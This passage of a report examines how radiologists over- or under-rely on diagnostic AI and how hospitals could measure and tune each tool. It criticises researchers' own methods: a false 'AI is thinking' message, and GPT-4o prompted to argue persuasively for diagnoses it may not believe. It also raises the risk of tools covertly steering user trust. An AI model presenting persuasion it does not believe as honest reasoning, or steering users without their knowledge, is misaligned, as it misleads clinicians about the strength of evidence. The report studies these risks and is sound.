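The explanations reduced the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, and accuracy on these cases rose by 10–19% when trust was low and 8–20% when it was high. Accuracy was highest when both kinds of explanation were used in the same session. Explanations worked less well when they appeared on every case, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate.

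Those experiments used a simulated AI, but Srinivasan and Thomason also tested both kinds of explanation on the science questions with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44.4% with the adjusting assistant and 65.1% without it. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42.4% with the adjusting assistant and 56.4% without it.

These effects are large, but the cases compared may have differed in ways other than the assistant used. The researchers randomly assigned people to the assistants but could not assign moments of low or high trust, and an explanation that changes someone's trust also changes which of her later cases count as low-trust. Each group had only 20 doctors, and people who were often distrustful contributed far more low-trust cases than others. The supporting explanations also came with a compulsory 15-second wait, which may account for part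 of their effect.

This method would be hard to use in a hospital because radiologists are unlikely to rate their trust after every scan and seldom learn the right answer immediately. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier cases instead, but none of their five methods produced estimates with a correlation above about 0.5 with people's actual ratings.

High trust can also be justified. The simulated AI was right on 71% of cases and the doctors on 74%, so there was much to gain from rechecking both. But Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is far more accurate than its user. Giving that user reasons to doubt the AI could lead them to reject more correct advice.

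### Matching the tool to the user's skills

An AI's mistakes do less harm if its user is good at spotting them. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers contribute to Alzheimer's research. The players watched videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. Without AI help, they recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones.

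The players then worked with one of three simulated AIs. All three were 75% accurate but made different mistakes. The 16 weakest players improved from 51% to 67% on average, with no significant difference between the AIs. The nine strongest stayed at 88%. For the 33 in the middle, results depended on the kind of mistakes the AI made.

| AI | Stalled vessels recognised by the AI | Flowing vessels recognised by the AI | Middle group alone | Middle group with AI |
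|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| Missed many stalls | 55% | 95% | 68% | 72% |
| Raised many false alarms | 95% | 55% | 70% | 80% |

Only the last improvement was statistically significant. This AI was strong where the players were weak, and they could recognise many of its false alarms because they were good at identifying flowing vessels. Six of the eight players in this group did better than the AI alone. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that two radiologists might need different settings on the same tool. One who overlooks faint tumours might benefit from more marks, while one who orders too many follow-up tests might benefit from fewer.

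The exact balance would not transfer to screening, because half of the videos showed a stall, whereas nearly all screening scans are healthy. An AI that recognised only 55% of healthy scans would raise about 450 false alarms in every 1,000 screening scans.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes a tool that learns how a particular expert responds to advice and speaks only when that is likely to help. The expert answers first, and the tool estimates how likely she is to change her answer. The benefit it can expect from disagreeing with her is

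expected gain = chance that she accepts × (chance that the tool is right − chance that she is right)

Suppose the tool is 80% likely to be right about a scan and the radiologist is 20% likely. If there is an even chance that she will accept the advice, showing it raises the chance of a right final answer by 30 percentage points. If she is so confident that the chance is only 5%, the gain is 3 points, which may not be worth the interruption. However, a tool that shows advice only when the expected gain is large enough could stop challenging experts when they are confidently wrong.

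Other systems try several kinds of help and learn which works best. Srinivasan and Thomason describe work by Bhatt and colleagues that uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours the more successful ones. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people will keep responding to the same help in the same way, when each experience with an AI can change a person's trust and therefore her next response.

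*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) supports the objection. It followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they began to use an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of its positive results, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned to recognise good advice, or they may have stopped checking it. Workload may also have contributed, as the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Whatever the reason, a profile of these radiologists from their first month would soon have been out of date.

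It is also unclear what a profile should contain. Srinivasan and Thomason list systems that adapt to people's skill, need for cognition or tendency to over-rely. Skill alone may not be enough, because in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* the effect of abstention depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how accurate they were.

### Has adapting to workload worked in diagnosis?

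A tool could also respond to how busy or tired the radiologist is, for example by showing only its most urgent marks when many scans are waiting. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) includes stress and fatigue among the conditions that a system might need to detect and adapt to, but it offers a framework, not an experiment. The experiments above adapted advice to trust or skill, and none adapted it to measured workload. We don't yet know whether doing so would make diagnosis more accurate.

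Measuring workload during a shift would be difficult. A questionnaire interrupts the work, pupil size is ambiguous, and the number of waiting scans doesn't show how hard they are. Even with a perfect measure, the right response would depend on the person. A forcing step might help a busy radiologist who accepts the AI's marks to save time, but it would give one who already ignores them another reason to do so.

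Forcing steps are also most burdensome when she has the least time. A 30-second wait on every scan would add more than eight hours to 1,000 scans. A ten-second pause on only the 320 scans where she and the tool disagree would add 53 minutes, but the tool can identify those scans only if she records her own answer first. If she is in a hurry, she may enter a careless answer just to see the tool's marks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase cognitive load and make people perform worse.

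Yet removing the ten-second pause on busy days could be a mistake, because time pressure made people over-rely on immediate advice in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment. If a department doesn't have time for the pause, giving each radiologist fewer scans may be safer than removing it.

### Learning how a changing tool behaves

An interface that adapts to the user may make it harder for her to learn when the tool is wrong. Suppose a radiologist's tool gives reasons to doubt its answer whenever her last trust rating was high. She could easily take these reasons as a sign that the answer for this scan is uncertain, when they were prompted by her rating. She might then reject a correct answer and misjudge which scans are difficult for the tool.

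People struggle to learn an AI's weaknesses even when its behaviour stays the same. After players in Inkpen and colleagues' study had worked through 80 videos with an AI, half of them with feedback, 72% did not agree that they knew what types of errors it made. Most thought it made as many mistakes on flowing vessels as on stalled ones, which was true of only one of the three versions. Adaptation gives users one more thing to work out, although none of these experiments tested whether it makes an AI's weaknesses harder to learn. Colleagues could also find it harder to warn each other about a tool that behaves differently for each of them.

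A simple safeguard is to explain each change. A radiologist who saw the message "You have accepted the last 20 marks, so here is a reason to check this one" would know that the prompt was about her behaviour, not the scan.

### When does steering trust become manipulation?

A tool that tracks a radiologist's trust could use that information to influence her without her knowledge. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using such methods to mislead people and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust.

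Some of the researchers' own methods are uncomfortably close to manipulation. The "AI is thinking" message was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning while the message was on the screen. To produce the supporting explanations for the simulated AI, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each option even if it didn't believe that option was correct. A doctor with low trust therefore saw a persuasive argument whether the AI's diagnosis was right or wrong. The explanations improved decisions on average, but they did not give the doctor an honest account of how strong the evidence was.

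The counterarguments in the test with Llama were more genuine because they reflected actual disagreement among the model's own answers. The model answered each question ten times and gave its reasoning each time. Users with high trust saw an argument against its main answer only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached a different answer.

The company that makes the tool may also have a conflict of interest in choosing which error to discourage. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable when doctors follow wrong advice. Its tool might then encourage more doubt than is good for patients. A company that wanted to show how often doctors accept its advice would have the opposite incentive. A hospital should therefore make the choice itself and tell its radiologists what it chose. It has good reason not to use an adjustment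 that works only while they don't know about it.

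## How could a hospital measure and tune each tool separately?

A hospital could tune each of its AI tools by repeating four steps. It would record how its radiologists respond to the tool's advice, find out which kind of mistake does more harm, test a change meant to reduce it, and measure again as the tool and its users change. Researchers have tried most of these steps, but no one appears to have tested the whole procedure, so it is only a proposal.

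Local measurement matters because results from elsewhere may not carry over. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* that software for finding polyps (growths in the bowel) did well in randomised trials, but that several trials under everyday conditions, including their own, did not repeat the result.

### What to record

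For each scan in a sample, the hospital needs to record the radiologist's first judgement, the tool's advice, her final decision and the correct diagnosis. Together these show the reliance pattern. The hospital should keep a separate record for each tool, because opposite faults can cancel out in a combined one. Suppose radiologists wrongly reject 40 correct marks from a collapsed-lung program and wrongly accept 40 false marks from a tumour program. A combined record would show equal amounts of under-reliance and over-reliance, so the hospital would see no reason to change either program.

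Recording a first judgement takes time. If it adds 15 seconds per scan, 300 scans take an extra 75 minutes. Recording can also change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure, because people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. The hospital could limit both problems by recording first judgements only in sample sessions, perhaps one a week. To check whether recording changes behaviour, it could compare how often final reports agree with the tool in those sessions and in ordinary ones.

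The counts show what radiologists do but not why. On perhaps one scan in ten, the software could prompt the radiologist to estimate how likely the tool is to be right and how likely she is. It could also log how many scans are waiting, without any effort from her. Mistakes that cluster in busy hours would point to workload. If she makes them in quiet hours too, and her estimates of the tool's accuracy are far from its record on that kind of scan, she probably has a wrong mental model of the tool. If her estimates are accurate and she still rejects good advice, the hospital should look at her confidence in herself, or at pressures such as the fear of a lawsuit. These patterns are only clues, since busy hours may also bring harder scans.

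Physical measures of workload are harder to fit into routine work. The equipment for *Radiology AI Lab*, a project that tracked readers' pupils, cost about €20,000 to €25,000, including viewing and reporting software that a hospital would already have. At least two observers attended every session. The lab also recorded heart-rate variability, which showed nothing significant by itself. A research hospital might take these measurements once for an important tool, but most hospitals would have to rely on questionnaires and the length of the queue.

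Existing checklists for clinical teamwork would not help much either. Shaikh and Eppich (2026) point out in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* that the established ones assess how people work with other people and don't capture whether someone's trust in an AI is calibrated or how good their decisions to override it are.

### Two tools with opposite faults

Two of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed show how a hospital could find the larger loss. The calculation divides the number of answers spoiled by each fault by the total number of decisions:

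loss from rejecting right advice = n(010) / all decisions

loss from accepting wrong advice = n(100) / all decisions

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal growths |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Right advice rejected | 238 (15.4%) | 251 (2.4%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 21 (1.4%) | 540 (5.1%) |
| Only the tool was right at first | 284 | 1,078 |
| Only the clinician was right at first | 223 | 1,494 |

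The MRI readers lost 15.4 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting correct advice and 1.4 by accepting wrong advice. The endoscopists lost 2.4 points by rejecting correct advice and 5.1 by accepting wrong advice. The MRI readers therefore need help accepting correct advice, such as training on where the tool is strong. The endoscopists need help catching the colorectal tool's errors, such as a pause before they can accept its answer. A hospital that applied the same training or the same pause to both tools would probably make one of them less useful.

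The two studies also involved different people and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the tools. A hospital could remove the difference in people by measuring the same radiologists with two tools, but this wouldn't remove the difference in tasks.

A simple change also can't recover the full losses. If a hospital persuades the MRI readers to accept an extra tenth of all the advice that contradicts them, they gain about 28 right answers and lose about 22. That raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, a small part of the 15.4. If the endoscopists reject an extra tenth of all the advice that contradicts them, they gain about 149 right answers and lose about 108, which also raises accuracy by 0.4 points. To recover more, a change has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

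For some tools, a general push to correct the more common error would even do harm. In the colitis dataset, clinicians rejected right advice 345 times and accepted wrong advice 141 times, so under-reliance was the larger loss. But the clinicians alone were right on 635 cases, and the tool alone on 519. If clinicians accepted an extra tenth of the advice that contradicted them, they would gain 52 right answers and lose 64. The hospital should therefore make both comparisons. The first shows which error loses more right answers, and the second shows whether accepting more or less advice across the board would help.

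The hospital should also count missed tumours separately from false alarms. In the running example, the radiologist rejected correct advice on 110 scans and accepted wrong advice on 50. Suppose that 2 of the 110 errors and 5 of the 50 were missed tumours, and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The 110 errors are then as bad as 208 false alarms and the 50 are as bad as 295, so over-reliance is the more serious problem even though it caused fewer than half as many errors.

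### Comparing the radiologist with and without the tool

Once the hospital has chosen a change, it needs a fair comparison, which random assignment provides. If it instead introduces a new display in March and compares March with February, the patients, staff and workload may have changed too.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that suits a working hospital because a person still makes every decision. The software computes the tool's advice for every case but shows it only for a random selection. Researchers can then compare decisions made with and without the advice, even when they never learn the truth about some cases.

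The missing truths are a problem because a hospital quickly learns whether patients have the disease only when the radiologist recalls them for more tests. Suppose a hospital shows the tool's marks on a random half of 20,000 screening scans and gets these results.

| Per 10,000 scans | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 55 | 62 |
| False alarms | 380 | 410 |

No one knows how many cancers the radiologists missed in either half. But because the halves are random, they should contain about the same number of cancers, so finding 7 more means missing 7 fewer. The total error rate in each half remains unknown, yet the difference between them is known:

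change in misses = cancers found without the tool − cancers found with the tool

The tool prevents 7 misses but causes 30 more false alarms, so it is worth having if a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly calculate the range of such ratios for which the data favour using the AI. With numbers this small, that range would be wide, and the 7 extra cancers detected could easily be due to chance.

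They developed the method for courts, where the opposite set of outcomes is missing. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether arrested people must pay cash bail, and no one could see what those who had to pay would have done if released without it. In a randomised trial, the judge disagreed with an algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when it was hidden and 25% when it was shown, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. A hospital that judged a tool by how often its doctors agreed with it would count the same result as a success.

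The same data can partly show how the tool would perform alone, since its answer is available for every case. But when the tool marked a scan and the radiologist cleared it, it is often unknown whether the patient had cancer. The method therefore calculates a range of results, from assuming that none of those patients had cancer to assuming that all of them did, and narrows it where data from the other half of the trial allow. In the bail trial, the ranges were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. It would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no risk. A large language model that had played no part in the trial also did worse than the judge when the researchers tested it on the same cases.

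A hospital could use old trial data in this way to screen a rival tool or a new operating threshold, but it would learn only how the tool might perform alone. It would have to show its radiologists the new marks to find out how they would respond.

### Should a trial assign scans, sessions or radiologists?

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on later ones. To make this more plausible, they used only each person's first arrest. The assumption is doubtful in a hospital, where a radiologist who has just seen the tool make a mistake may treat the next scan differently, whether or not that scan comes with advice. They also assume that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. This second assumption would fail if, for example, a radiologist told a patient that the AI had found nothing and the patient then ignored a new symptom.

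The right unit to randomise depends on the change being tested. The hospital could show confidence labels on randomly chosen scans if radiologists soon get used to seeing them on some scans and not others. A new order of work, such as judging each scan before seeing the AI's answer, is easier to follow for a whole session, so the hospital could assign sessions at random. Radiologists can't forget a lesson on the AI's weak spots before their next session, so the hospital would have to either give the lesson to randomly chosen radiologists or give it to everyone on randomly chosen dates.

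If the radiologists use two tools, the hospital should keep measuring both while it changes one, because a warning about the tumour program could also make them doubt the collapsed-lung program.

A hospital could use simulation to study failures that are too rare to study in a trial. Shaikh and Eppich recommend exposing clinicians to AI errors in simulated cases, where following or overriding the AI can't harm a patient. They also call for studies that follow trainees from simulation into practice, because good performance in a simulated case may not carry over.

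### How many scans would it take?

A hospital needs fewer scans to find the larger loss than to test a remedy. In 100 scans like those in the running example, it would expect about 11 rejections of right advice and 5 acceptances of wrong advice, a difference that could easily be chance. In 300 scans it would expect about 33 and 15, which would be fairly convincing evidence that rejecting right advice is the larger loss.

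To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group in a trial needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

scans. If a remedy raises the radiologists' accuracy with the tool from 78% to 81%, the answer is about 2,840 scans per group. Someone would have to establish the truth for all 5,680.

The hospital could check fewer scans by focusing on those where the tool and the radiologist disagree at first. These make up 320 in every 1,000 scans and account for almost all of the tool's influence. On them, the same remedy raises accuracy from 50% to about 59%, so each group needs only 440 disagreements, which would come from about 1,370 scans. A panel of specialists would have to check about 880 disagreements in all, without knowing which answer came from the tool. The panel should also check a random sample of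 the agreements, because people sometimes overturn an answer they share with the tool, as the endoscopists did in about 5% of such cases.

A panel can be wrong too, and it may miss the same faint tumours as the radiologist and the tool. To measure misses, the hospital would do better to use archived scans of patients whose diagnosis later became clear. An archive can supply years of rare cases at once, although radiologists may read old scans less carefully when they know no patient depends on the answer.

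The formula assumes that every scan gives independent information. If the hospital assigns radiologists to groups, it has to multiply the number of scans by

1 + (scans per radiologist − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in accuracy that comes from differences between radiologists. With 300 scans each and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs about seven times as many scans. Few hospitals could manage that alone. It is usually better for each radiologist to work under both arrangements, so that her own skill largely cancels out, or for several hospitals to run the trial together.

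### When an update moves the errors

A software update can undo what radiologists have learned. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the assembly-line experiments, showed in other work in 2019 that an AI can become more accurate while the person using it becomes less accurate. They measure the *compatibility* of an update by

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

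In the earlier example, the radiologist followed the tool on the 800 clear scans and read the 200 with overlapping ribs herself, and together they got 872 right. Suppose a new version of the tool corrects 130 of the old errors and makes 100 new ones. It is right on 830 scans instead of 800. It is still right on 700 of the 800 scans the old version got right, so its compatibility is 87.5%.

If most of the new errors are on clear scans, the update can make their combined results worse. Suppose the new version is right on 660 of the clear scans, down from 720, and on 170 of the others, up from 80. As long as she follows her old policy, together they get 660 + 152 = 812 right, which is 60 fewer than before. Once she learns where the new version makes errors, she should follow it on both kinds of scan and get 830 right. That is still 42 fewer than with the old version. The tool now gets 60 fewer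 clear scans right, and on the others, where she was already fairly good, it gets only 18 more right than she did.

Retraining her would recover 18 of the lost answers, but the other 42 will stay lost unless the hospital keeps the old version or she finds another way to tell when the new one is wrong. A compatibility score doesn't separate these two losses, and it gives new errors on scans she reads herself the same weight as new errors on scans she leaves to the tool.

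Before switching to a new version, a hospital could run both versions on the same archived scans and list the errors that only the new one makes, grouped by kind of scan. This takes no radiologist's time if the correct answers are already on file. If the new errors form a pattern, the hospital can teach it to radiologists before the switch, then repeat the count of reliance patterns afterwards. Developers can also make new versions more compatible with the old ones. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

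### Does using a tool erode unaided skill?

The radiologist can correct the tool only if she can still read a scan without it. A 2025 study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, raises the concern that regular use of AI weakens this kind of skill. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it regularly and 22.4% afterwards. The study observed doctors before and after AI arrived and did not assign them to use it, so another change over the same period may explain the drop.

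*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
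|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but they found no evidence that AI had taught the doctors or made them worse.

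The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the 2025 study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The researchers also planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The formula above gives about 1,370, so the planned comparisons had only about an even chance of detecting such a change. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth, so their results may not conflict.

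Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling" and suggests that trainees interpret images before seeing the AI's assessment and study cases in which the AI was wrong. Wu also thinks radiologists should be able to practise safely without AI, since not every hospital will have it. The suggestions are sensible, but testing them would mean following trainees for years.

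A hospital can partly check radiologists' unaided skill from the first judgements in its records, which they make before seeing the tool's marks. But a radiologist may read less carefully if she knows the marks are about to appear, so occasional sessions with the tool switched off would be a better test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 76% to 70%, a hospital would need about 855 scans in each of the two periods it compares. That is too many for one radiologist, but a department of twenty would need only about 43 each per period. The department could then tell whether its average accuracy had fallen, but not which radiologists had got worse.

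### What the law asks for

The text of the European Union's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended to July 2026, requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly and override it. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias.

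Article 14 doesn't mention under-reliance, which caused the larger loss for the MRI readers. A company could try to meet its duty with a general warning about over-reliance, but that could backfire with readers who already rely on the tool too little. The article also covers information about the tool's strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't require hospitals to count cases of over-reliance or under-reliance.

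Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for placing responsibility for automation bias mainly on the companies that provide AI. A system's design and the setting in which people use it can both cause the bias, and a company has little control over how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias. This is understandable, because a radiologist can know about it and still accept a wrong mark.

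These requirements do not yet apply to diagnostic tools. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that EU governments had given final approval to changes in the Act. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is the late arrival of technical standards that would give companies an accepted way to show that they comply. By October, only the quality management standard had appeared.

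The rules may change again before then. AI medical devices currently fall under both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law, which starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose for a device (Manis, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). In December 2025, the Commission proposed reforming the device law, and Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* describes the proposal as still open to changes in September 2026. That month, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Some of the association's members certify medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

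In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more emphasis on user testing. Its non-binding 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each distinct user group carry out a device's critical tasks. In its 2022 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA warned that automation bias increases when users have to act urgently. The agency replaced that document with a more permissive version in January 2026, but software that analyses medical images still counts as a medical device.

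A test with 15 users has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, such as a mark that people overlook because of its colour. It can show whether radiologists lose more by rejecting correct advice or by accepting wrong advice only if each of them reads many scans, including some that the tool gets wrong.
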